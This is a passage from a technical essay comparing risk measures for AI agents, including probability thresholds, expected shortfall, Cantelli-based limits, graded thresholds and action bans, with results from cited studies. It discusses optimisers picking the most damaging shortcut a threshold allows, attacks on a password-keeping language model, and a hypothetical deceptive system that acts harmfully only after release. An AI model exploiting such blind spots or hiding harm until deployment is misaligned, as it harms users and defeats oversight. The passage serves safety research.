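| 8 | 26.8 | 66% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 37% | 397.2 |

With one hazard, ten of the 100 episodes went over budget, at an average cost of 40.9. With two hazards, only six did, but they must have cost at least 177 on average, because the worst ten episodes cost 1,162 in total and the four of those within budget cost at most 100 together. A threshold with c = 25 and δ = 8% would reject the one-hazard policy and approve the two-hazard policy, whose over-budget episodes cost more than four times as much on average. The policies for four and 16 hazards went over budget almost equally often, but expected shortfall was nearly five times higher with 16.

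The table shows that breach frequency can be a poor guide to severity among policies that ordinary training produces. The environments differ and each had only one training run, which is too little evidence to conclude that an optimiser will select for large breaches. The two-hazard policy earned nothing from its breaches, so a bad tail need not come from a profitable shortcut.

### Cantelli's inequality

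Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, want to enforce a probability threshold, but they train on the mean and variance of the cost instead of counting breaches. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality. If a loss L has mean m and standard deviation s, then for any t > 0,

P(L − m ≥ t) ≤ s² / (s² + t²).

The proof is short.

1. Add any number u ≥ 0 to both sides of L − m ≥ t. Whenever L − m ≥ t, the square of L − m + u is at least (t + u)².
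2. The average of that square is s² + u². A non-negative quantity with average a exceeds or equals b with probability at most a/b, so the chance in question is at most (s² + u²) / (t + u)².
3. The choice u = s²/t makes this bound as small as possible and gives the inequality.

Setting t = c − m and requiring the bound to be at most δ gives a test that uses only the mean and standard deviation:

m + s × √(1/δ − 1) ≤ c.

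At δ = 2% the square root is 7, so the limit must lie at least seven standard deviations above the mean. For a Gaussian loss, 2.05 would be enough. The larger number is needed because the guarantee must hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

Policy B, which passed a 2% threshold with c = 0, fails this test because its average loss of 9.01 is above c. Its standard deviation is about 99.6, so it would pass only with a limit of at least 9.01 + 7 × 99.6, or about 706. The version of B that gains 20 in its good cases also fails, even though it gains on average, because it would need a limit of about 701. If B's rare loss grows, the limit it needs grows almost in proportion, so the test's result depends on severity even though the test was designed to enforce a probability.

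The reason, according to Tangri and Calliess, is that among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the worst possible VaR equals the worst possible expected shortfall. Any policy that passes the Cantelli test therefore has at most a δ chance of exceeding c and an expected shortfall of at most c.

The disadvantage is that large gains raise the variance just as large losses do. Suppose a policy gains 100 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. It never loses anything, but it fails the test with c = 0 because its mean loss is −10 and its standard deviation is 30. This matters less in the experiments, where the cost measures only harm. Even there, the test rejects some policies that satisfy both the threshold and a limit on expected shortfall.

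### Three kinds of limit in training

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other algorithms at δ = 2%. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to move forward without using too much battery power. PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. They trained each algorithm 30 times per task. The table shows how often the total cost exceeded the limit during the second half of training, followed by the average reward:

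| Limit used in training | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 69.4%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |
| Probability (CPO) | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| Expected shortfall (CVaR-CPO) | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Expected shortfall (CPPO) | 4.8%, 48 | 4.5%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 1.00 |
| Mean and variance (Canary) | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

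Canary was the only method whose average breach rate was below 2% in all three tasks. But it earned less than half as much reward as the probability-limited agent in EcoAnt and a third as much in PointGoal.

The limit on expected shortfall is stricter than the threshold, but in EcoAnt the policies from both algorithms that used it exceeded c in more than 2% of episodes, so training had not enforced the limit.

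Canary often missed its own target as well. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, none of the 60 training runs settled on a policy that passed the Cantelli test. The test requires the limit to be seven standard deviations above the mean, but it was typically 6.1 above in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. Most of these policies still met the 2% threshold because Cantelli's inequality is cautious, but they lack the guarantee about expected shortfall.

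The same figures are evidence against assuming that an agent's costs are Gaussian. Under a Gaussian model, the probability of a breach at those distances from the mean would be on the order of one in a billion for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal. The actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. Tetteh and Fleming tested an algorithm that estimates expected shortfall from a Gaussian model of cost. On one locomotion task, its actual expected shortfall averaged 180, against a budget of 25. The conditions under which VaR and expected shortfall agree therefore did not hold even in these simple simulations.

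### Too few bad episodes to learn from

An algorithm has to estimate both the quantity it limits and how a change in the policy would affect it. Tangri and Calliess compare the methods by the variance of an estimate relative to the square of the true value. For a batch of N episodes, and up to a constant factor, this relative variance is

- 1/(pN) for a probability limit, where p is the current chance of a breach;
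- 1/(δN) for a limit on expected shortfall;
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli limit, where f is the chance that an episode has any cost at all.

In a batch of 1,000 episodes with p = 0.2% and δ = 2%, an average of only two episodes contain a breach. 13.5% of batches contain none, and from those the algorithm cannot distinguish safe from dangerous behaviour. Expected shortfall uses the 20 worst episodes, and the Cantelli limit uses all 1,000 if every episode has some cost. As δ shrinks, the Cantelli estimate stays stable, while the estimates for the other two limits become unreliable. Measurements on IcyLake followed this pattern.

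The Cantelli estimate's advantage depends on frequent small costs. A robot always uses some battery power, so its ordinary episodes contain information about the bad ones. An agent that usually does no damage but destroys a database once in 1,000 runs has f = 0.1%. A batch of 1,000 episodes then contains about one informative episode, so for rare, sudden catastrophes like this the Cantelli estimate is as poor as the other two.

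Lack of data may also explain a result that appears to count against expected shortfall. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained teams of five agents to defend a simulated company network. An episode counted as catastrophic if the average level of security alerts exceeded a fixed value. A team trained with extra weight on the worst episodes had a catastrophic rate of 9.0%, compared with 1.5% for a team trained only to maximise average reward.

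Silva's explanation is that training was too short for the agents to collect the variety of episodes this method needs. The details support this explanation. The method learns only from the worst 10% of episodes in each batch, measured by reward, so with fewer than 20 episodes in a batch it learns from a single episode. The team's results were close to those of agents choosing actions at random. Its average reward was −5,131, compared with −5,149 for the random agents, which had a catastrophic rate of 10.7%.

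The comparison is weak for other reasons too. Each rate comes from one training run, with about nine catastrophes in 100 episodes for the reweighted team and about three in 200 for the plain one. The method changed which rewards the agents learned from, and did not limit the expected shortfall of any cost. The definition of catastrophe is also doubtful, since a team that never responded to attacks had a rate of zero. Silva's result is a reason for caution about training on very few episodes, but it provides little evidence on whether expected shortfall is the right quantity to limit.

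### Training for a predictable tail

If the worst cases are too rare to observe, a developer might try to predict them from milder ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses a forecasting method that Erik Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. The developer gives each test input a risk score, such as the probability that a language model reveals a secret. If the scores are put on a suitable scale, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score often declines roughly linearly as that score rises. The developer fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer inputs.

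For example, if one input in 100 scores above 20 and one in 1,000 scores above 30, extending the line gives one in 10,000 above 40. If the tail is exactly straight, the average excess above any level is the same, about 4.3 in this example. Expected shortfall is then always VaR plus 4.3, so the average severity of scores beyond VaR can be calculated from VaR itself.

The forecast fails if deployment contains a rare kind of input missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to have a more predictable tail. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

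In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 contained almost three on average. The experiment's training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods greatly reduced the highest probability of a leak.

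In a grid world where 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, the new training reduced the error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for higher reward did. It also reduced the agent's worst loss of reward to less than a third of its original value. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the original forecast was too optimistic for all eleven language models. A gentler version of the training, tested on one small model, reduced the squared error on these prompts by a factor of 3.2.

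Tail risk can become easier to predict while getting worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed a safeguard that discouraged training from raising risk scores, and kept the same split of inputs throughout, the squared prediction error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The score measures how likely a leak is but not how much damage it would do, so a developer who wants to forecast severity would have to build it into the score.

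### A direct test of the blind spot

None of the four studies trained one agent under a probability threshold and another under expected shortfall and then compared their losses beyond the threshold. Tangri and Calliess came closest. They trained agents under both kinds of limit, but reported only how often costs exceeded the limit, not by how much. Banerjee and colleagues likewise counted how often a policy was worse than the reference. Research on training under VaR limits goes back at least to Yinlam Chow and colleagues in 2017, so an older comparison may exist.

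A direct test could turn the earlier example with two shortcuts into a small grid world. Both shortcuts exceed the loss limit c, one only slightly, while the other does damage D, which the experimenter can vary from 100 to 10,000. As before, the more harmful shortcut earns slightly more reward, which does not account for the damage.

1. Train 30 agents under P(L > c) ≤ 5% and 30 under a limit on expected shortfall at 5%, with the same learning algorithm and the same starting conditions. Repeat this for each value of D.
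2. Compare the groups once with c as the limit on both measures, and once with the limit on expected shortfall adjusted until both groups earn the same average reward. Without the second comparison, the agents limited by expected shortfall might do less damage merely because their limit is stricter.
3. Run each finished policy for 10,000 new episodes. At a breach rate of 5%, this gives about 500 breaches per policy. Record their frequency, the average damage when one occurs, and expected shortfall.
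4. Calculate the same quantities exactly, which is possible in a small enough grid, to separate the effect of the limit from errors in estimating it.
5. Repeat the training with the rewards of the two shortcuts exchanged, so that the more harmful one earns slightly less.

If agents exploit the blind spot, those trained under the threshold will choose the more harmful shortcut and keep their breach rate near 5% however large D becomes. Agents trained under the expected shortfall limit will use that shortcut less often as D grows, or switch to the milder one. When the rewards for the two shortcuts are swapped, agents under the threshold should also switch to the milder one. If they choose the milder shortcut in both versions, the learning algorithm has another tendency to avoid large damage, and the optimisation theory overstates the danger for agents trained this way.

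The grid could also test combined risks. Two agents that each satisfy the 5% threshold could run side by side, once with independent failures and once with a shared defect, while the experimenter records their total loss.

### Losses rarer than the number of runs

Simulation can show whether learning algorithms find the policies that theory predicts, but only for harms that the simulation contains. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, an episode has 1,000 steps, each adding at most one point of cost, so its total cost can't exceed 1,000. These tasks therefore can't include an action whose damage has no practical upper limit.

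The number of runs also limits what the experiments can show. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a failure that one prompt in 100 million triggers. A test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, while a deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about 100 that trigger it.

Measuring expected shortfall does not remove this limit. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per episode of doing damage of 100,000 and otherwise does none. Its true expected shortfall at 10% is 1,000. A test of 100 episodes, the number Tetteh and Fleming used for each policy, has a 90% chance of containing no disaster. If it contains none, the estimated probability of harm and expected shortfall would both be zero.

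## What the alternatives repair and what they cost

A replacement for the probability threshold has to respond to the size of losses beyond the limit, give a safe total when an operator combines several agents, be possible to estimate from a realistic number of runs, and hold up when an optimiser searches for its weak points. Expected shortfall, graded thresholds and outright bans each meet some of these requirements, and the plain threshold has an advantage in estimation.

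### How much a rare catastrophe counts

Suppose an agent loses 10 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise. Its expected shortfall at the 99% level (δ = 1%) is 10. If one case in a million also brings a loss of 1,000, that loss contributes

1,000 × 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.1,

so expected shortfall rises to about 10.1. A developer could cancel the increase by cutting the ordinary loss from 10 to 9.9. The rare loss would have to reach 100,000 before it counted as much as all the ordinary bad cases together.

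Whether this dilution is a fault depends on who bears the loss. A large company that can absorb a loss of 1,000 has no reason to give it extra weight, but averaging understates the loss for a company it would bankrupt. In that case, the designers can use a much smaller δ. At one in a million, expected shortfall is 1,000, but they have to estimate a much rarer part of the distribution. They can also cap the average squared loss, as Armstrong and Brigo proposed.

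### Expected shortfall as a worst case

Expected shortfall also protects against some errors in the probabilities. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, a set of lecture notes, presents it as the answer to a worst-case problem. If p(s) is the estimated probability of outcome s, expected shortfall is the highest average loss under any distribution q that satisfies

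q(s) ≤ p(s)/δ for every outcome s.

With δ = 5%, q may make any outcome up to 20 times as likely as the designers estimated. The worst choice of q puts as much probability as it can on the largest loss, then on the next largest, until the total reaches 100%. In the example of the agent that runs an order system, this gives:

| Outcome | Loss | Estimated probability | Highest allowed | Worst case |
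|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaked | 200 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Customer records corrupted | 50 | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| A day's orders lost | 20 | 4% | 80% | 40% |
| Everything else | 5 or less | 93% | 100% | 0% |

The average loss in the last column is 40 + 20 + 8 = 68, the same expected shortfall as before. An agent with an expected shortfall of at most c therefore has an average loss of at most c even if the designers underestimated the probability of every bad outcome by a factor of up to 20. Expected shortfall is also subadditive, because the distribution that is worst for two agents together can't be worse for either agent than that agent's own worst distribution.

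The protection doesn't cover an outcome to which the model gives a probability of zero, because 20 times zero is still zero. This happened with the mortgage securities at UBS. If the true probability of a leak is 1 in 1,000 and the model's estimate is 1 in a million, the guarantee covers the error only when δ is 0.1% or less.

Simeone shows that VaR is also a worst case, but over a set of outcomes instead of distributions. The decision-maker discards outcomes with a total probability of at most δ, chosen to make the worst remaining loss as small as possible, and that loss is the VaR. In the example, the leak and the corrupted records have a total probability of 3% and can be discarded. The lost orders have a probability of 4%, and discarding them too would exceed δ, so the worst remaining loss is 20. VaR thus leaves out the outcomes that expected shortfall weights most heavily.

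### Rewarding honest forecasts

The best statistical argument for VaR concerns how forecasts are scored. Suppose a developer asks two outside testers to forecast an agent's weekly losses and wants to pay the more accurate one. The developer needs a score, where lower is better, that depends only on the forecast and the loss that later occurs. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls a quantity elicitable if there is a score whose expected value is lowest exactly when the forecaster reports the true value.

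An average is elicitable, because squared error is such a score. The probability in a threshold is elicitable for the same reason, since it is the average of a number that is 1 when a breach occurs and 0 otherwise. Quantiles are elicitable too. For a VaR forecast x, one suitable score is

x + max(L − x, 0)/δ.

Rockafellar and Uryasev find expected shortfall by minimising the average of this score. The average is lowest when a forecaster reports the true VaR, so reporting it gives the best score. Expected shortfall is that lowest average, which no forecaster reports directly.

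No score can do the same for expected shortfall alone. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) cites Gneiting, among others, for this result. A small example proves it. Task A causes a loss of 10 every week. Task B causes a loss of 20 with probability 2.5% and no loss otherwise. At δ = 5%, both have an expected shortfall of 10.

1. Suppose some score made honesty the best policy. A forecast of 10 would then have the lowest expected score for task A, and also for task B.
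2. Let a coin toss decide each week which task the agent does. The expected score of any forecast is now the average of its scores for the two tasks, so 10 is still the best forecast.
3. But the worst 5% of cases now consist of a loss of 20 with probability 1.25% and a loss of 10 with probability 3.75%. Expected shortfall is 12.5, so the score rewards a wrong answer.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes that comparing the errors of competing forecasts of such a quantity cannot show which forecast is best. Using an unsuitable score can be worse than using none. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that absolute or squared error, applied to a quantity it does not fit, can rank a skilful forecast below one that simply predicts no change.

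The objection loses much of its force if testers report two numbers. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* proves that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. The coin-toss argument no longer applies, because task A has a VaR of 10 and task B a VaR of 0, so the correct pairs differ. When expected shortfall is positive, one score for a pair of forecasts (v, e) is

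ln(e) + [v + max(L − v, 0)/δ] / e.

For any e, the expected value of the bracket is lowest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals expected shortfall. What remains is ln(e) + ES/e, which is lowest at e = ES. The order system, with a true pair of 20 and 68, gives these expected scores:

| Forecast of VaR | Forecast of expected shortfall | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68 | 5.22 |
| 20 | 40 | 5.39 |
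| 20 | 100 | 5.29 |
| 5 | 68 | 5.31 |
| 50 | 68 | 5.40 |

Anyone who calculates expected shortfall normally has VaR as well, so asking for both costs little.

VaR keeps an advantage when a tester is checking a single forecast rather than comparing two. If losses are continuous, weeks are independent and the VaR forecast is correct, the number of breaches follows the same binomial distribution whatever the losses look like. A tester can therefore tell that ten breaches in 100 weeks are too many for δ = 5% without modelling the tail. To tell whether an average loss of 90 in the worst weeks contradicts a forecast of 68, the tester must know how much tail losses vary, and testers usually know little about that. The Basel Committee kept VaR for approving trading desks because of this difficulty.

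### Errors in the data

Quantiles are also less sensitive than expected shortfall to a few erroneous records. The agent in the earlier example had losses of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 in its six worst weeks out of 100, giving a VaR of 10 and an expected shortfall of 40. If a clerk enters the 60 as 6,000, VaR stays at 10 and expected shortfall jumps to 1,228. In 2010, Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo showed that subadditivity conflicts in general with this kind of robustness.

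This has both an advantage and a drawback for an AI agent. VaR is still 10 if the loss really was 6,000, because a measure that is unaffected by false reports of a disaster in the tail is also unaffected by true ones. A developer can check a few extreme records by hand more easily than recover information that the measure never used.

When an agent has only a few possible outcomes, VaR can be too sensitive to small changes in their estimated probabilities. Suppose the agent loses either 100 or nothing. If the estimated probability of the loss rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, VaR at the 95% level jumps from 0 to 100, whereas expected shortfall rises only from 98 to 100.

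Even with perfect records, the precision of an expected shortfall estimate depends on how rare and how large the worst losses are. With 299 weeks of data on the order system, the standard error is roughly a third of the true value, both for expected shortfall at 5% and for the probability of losing more than 20. If the data leak were 100 times rarer and caused a loss 100 times as large, expected shortfall would rise only from 68 to 72, but its standard error would grow to more than three times its value. The standard error of the probability would still be only about 40% of the probability itself.

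### How many runs a one-in-a-million event takes

Both measures run into the same obstacle when the catastrophe is very rare. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, an event with probability μ appears on average once in 1/μ ordinary runs. For a one-in-a-million event:

- A million independent runs have a 37% chance of containing no example at all.
- About 3 million runs are necessary for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the same calculation that gave 299 runs for a 1% limit.
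- About 100 million runs are necessary to estimate the probability with a standard error of 10%, because that takes around 100 examples.

The agent that runs an order system for a week at a time would need about 57,000 years to complete 3 million runs. Simulation can shorten that if the simulated weeks include whatever causes the failure.

Expected shortfall also remains uncertain after three million runs without a disaster. A billion-dollar disaster with a probability just under one in a million could still go unseen in those runs, and it would add about $100,000 to expected shortfall at the 99% level.

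Widely used systems do reach these numbers after release. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### Estimating failures without waiting for them

Researchers have several ways to reduce the number of runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They estimated probabilities of harmful answers of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

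Liu and colleagues keep the original model but allocate the samples differently. Their method pauses the model partway through writing and sorts the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each represent 1% of the probability and two of them look suspicious. The method copies the suspicious answers until there are 50 and thins the others to 50. Each suspicious copy now represents 0.04% (2% divided by 50) and each ordinary answer 1.96%. If five suspicious copies and no ordinary answers turn out harmful, the estimate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%. Because each group keeps its total probability, the estimate is right on average however badly the method sorts the answers.

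Bad sorting still wastes samples. In a test with a small story-writing model, where a toxic ending had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, while random sorting was only 0.18 times as efficient. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

This method's weighted answers remain usable if the designers change the definition of harm. Liu and colleagues ran the method for a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same answers for cut-offs of 4.5, 4 and 3. At the cut-off of 3, the weighted-ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%, compared with about 60% for two methods that steer the model towards the original event. A developer could therefore get probabilities for several degrees of harm from one set of runs, although reusing samples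 for an event more extreme than the original would leave fewer examples.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular next word or word fragment. These events are still rarer, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Their method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. For example, an event with a probability of about one in a million can be split into twenty steps, each with a chance of one half given the one before, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step's probability. They apply the method to the model's internal activations using a fitted distribution, so the estimate is wrong if the tail of that distribution is wrong.

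The competing methods that search through possible inputs often found no example of the event and estimated its probability as zero. Another method, which recombines parts of observed activations as though they were independent, gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from one target to the next.

Splitting won or tied under a score that penalised over- and underestimates about equally, but the method that overestimated won under one that penalised underestimates much more. Under either score, a forecaster who knew the true probability would do best to report it. A developer approving a dangerous agent should probably prefer the score that penalises underestimates more, but a method can win under it by being systematically too pessimistic.

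Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the most ambitious approach, in which one might calculate a probability from a network's structure without using samples. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100, the estimate is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. That calculation assumes the features activate independently. If the same inputs activate all 20, the true probability is 1 in 100. LTCM's models went wrong in a similar way when markets that had seemed separate moved together.

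*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea. Its method starts with a description of the inputs' distribution (means, covariances and corrections for departures from a Gaussian) and calculates how each layer of the network changes it. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

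However, the networks were random and the inputs were Gaussian. Wu and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover trained networks, whose weights have structure from training. A developer would most want to examine that structure.

All these estimates also depend on which inputs the testers consider and how they recognise harm. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive system that would act harmfully only on a particular input it expects to receive after release. If the testers can't produce that input, even a precise estimate for their own inputs misses the danger. The center also points out that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, but it hopes for estimates good enough to detect a system that sometimes causes harm deliberately.

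Better estimates of this kind help users of a threshold as much as users of expected shortfall. They give the probability of an event, but someone still has to judge how bad the event would be.

### Several thresholds for several degrees of harm

Graded thresholds ask for less than a number for every outcome. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that safety-oriented standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. Aviation has turned that idea into limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner systems, AC 25.1309-1, sorts failure conditions into classes by their effects:

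| Class | Effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
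| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators reached the last figure by dividing up a total, as the union bound requires. They accepted a chance of 1 in 10 million per hour that an aircraft's systems would cause a serious accident, assumed about 100 failure conditions that could do so, and gave each an equal share.

For an AI agent, a designer might require

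- P(L ≥ 10) ≤ 1%,
- P(L ≥ 1,000) ≤ 0.01%,
- P(L ≥ 1,000,000) ≤ 0.00001%.

If no loss can exceed M, these limits also bound the average loss. The average is highest when the policy uses every allowance in full and each loss lies at the top of its range:

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the average, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 0.99% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.00999% | 99.9 |
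| 1,000,000 to M | 0.00001% | M / 10,000,000 |

The average loss is therefore at most 119.7 + M/10,000,000. With only the 1% limit, the bound would be 9.9 + M/100, so the extra limits reduce the effect of M by a factor of 100,000.

Within the top class, graded thresholds don't distinguish between larger and smaller losses any more than a single threshold does. A policy with a 1 in 10 million chance of losing a million passes all three limits, and so does one with the same chance of losing a trillion. The bound on expected loss therefore depends on the largest possible loss, M. It is about 220 if M is a billion and about 100,000 if M is a trillion. Only a cap on the loss itself, such as a spending cap, limits how large M can be.

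An optimiser that earns slightly more from more damaging shortcuts will pick damage just below 1,000 where the 1% limit applies and just below a million where the 0.01% limit applies. In the top class, which has no upper limit, it will always favour more damage. Narrower classes help below the top class. Adding thresholds at 100, 10,000 and 100,000, with probabilities that fall in proportion, reduces the fixed part of the bound from 119.7 to 14.4.

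In the limit, this gives a continuous line. The US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams use such a line for part of their range, where the tolerated probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. If P(L ≥ x) ≤ 0.1/x for every x from 10 upwards, the average loss is at most 10 + 0.1 × ln(M/10). That is 11.2 if M is a million and 12.5 if M is a trillion, so M hardly affects the bound. But the designer has to show that a loss of a trillion has a probability of at most 1 in 10 trillion.

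Even in the three-class version, demonstrating the top limit by counting takes 30 million clean runs. Aircraft manufacturers calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of parts and from backups that fail independently, instead of flying billions of hours to prove their limits. If two systems fail independently, each in 1 hour in 100,000, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. An AI developer who uses a second copy of a model to check the first can't multiply the probabilities this way, because both copies may make the same mistake.

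Aviation also has a rule without a probability in it. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### Forbidding an action altogether

Designers can apply the same kind of rule to an agent by removing an action from its options. For example, an agent without the credentials to delete the customer database can't delete it. Unlike a probability threshold, this rule doesn't tolerate a small chance of disaster, which an optimiser could exploit by choosing the most profitable disaster within the limit. It also doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability or a loss.

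The difficulty then becomes making the list of forbidden actions complete. An agent that can't delete the database may still be able to overwrite every record in it, and if overwriting brings more reward, training will teach the agent to do it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature for systems whose abilities depend on their tools and instructions. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes whatever nobody thought of, but this also rules out many useful actions.

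A ban that holds for each agent usually holds for the group. If none of ten agents can delete the database, the group can't either. The exception is harm that results from combining two permitted actions. If one agent may copy customer data into a shared folder and another may publish shared folders, together they can leak the data without either breaking a rule.

Banning outcomes is far more restrictive than banning actions. Simeone observes that expected shortfall approaches the worst possible result as δ approaches zero. A rule that no catastrophe may be possible limits the worst possible result, and few useful actions would satisfy it. For example, almost any change to a hospital's software could contribute to a death through some chain of events.

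Doing nothing may not satisfy it either. Suppose an agent adjusts a patient's ventilator. Each available adjustment has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and leaving the settings alone has a 5% chance. A ban on every potentially harmful adjustment forces the agent to leave the settings alone, which is the most dangerous choice. The Alignment Research Center makes the same point about filters, which can be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback action. Simeone's framework allows for a fallback action whose result is guaranteed in every state that fits the observations, and for handing the decision to a person. The fallback action and the person must both be in place before the ban takes effect, and the person must be able to answer in time.

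### The measures compared

The table includes the cap on average squared loss. The square roots of the agents' caps add up, so if two agents each have a cap of 100, the average square of their total loss is at most (10 + 10)² = 400. Squaring also makes estimates of the average depend even more on the rarest losses.

| Measure | Does it respond to severity? | Does it add up safely? | Can testers estimate it? | Does it survive an optimiser? |
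|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold (VaR limit) | Only up to the loss limit c | Only if the operator divides δ and c among the agents | Yes, by counting, with about 3/δ clean runs | No, if the reward omits damage beyond c |
| Expected shortfall | Yes, but rare losses count only in proportion to their probability | Yes | Poorly when a few extreme losses dominate; forecasts need VaR alongside | Yes, unless the gains from ruin can grow without bound |
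| Cap on average squared loss | Yes, more than in proportion to size | Yes, through square roots | Less easily than expected shortfall | Usually, even for a trader with limited liability |
| Graded thresholds | Between classes, but not within the top one | Only if the operator divides every limit | Yes for the lower classes; the top class needs evidence beyond counting | Only if losses have a maximum |
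| Ban on listed actions | It has no need to, for those actions | Yes, unless permitted actions do harm together | No estimate needed, but the list must be complete | Yes for listed actions, but not for unlisted substitutes |
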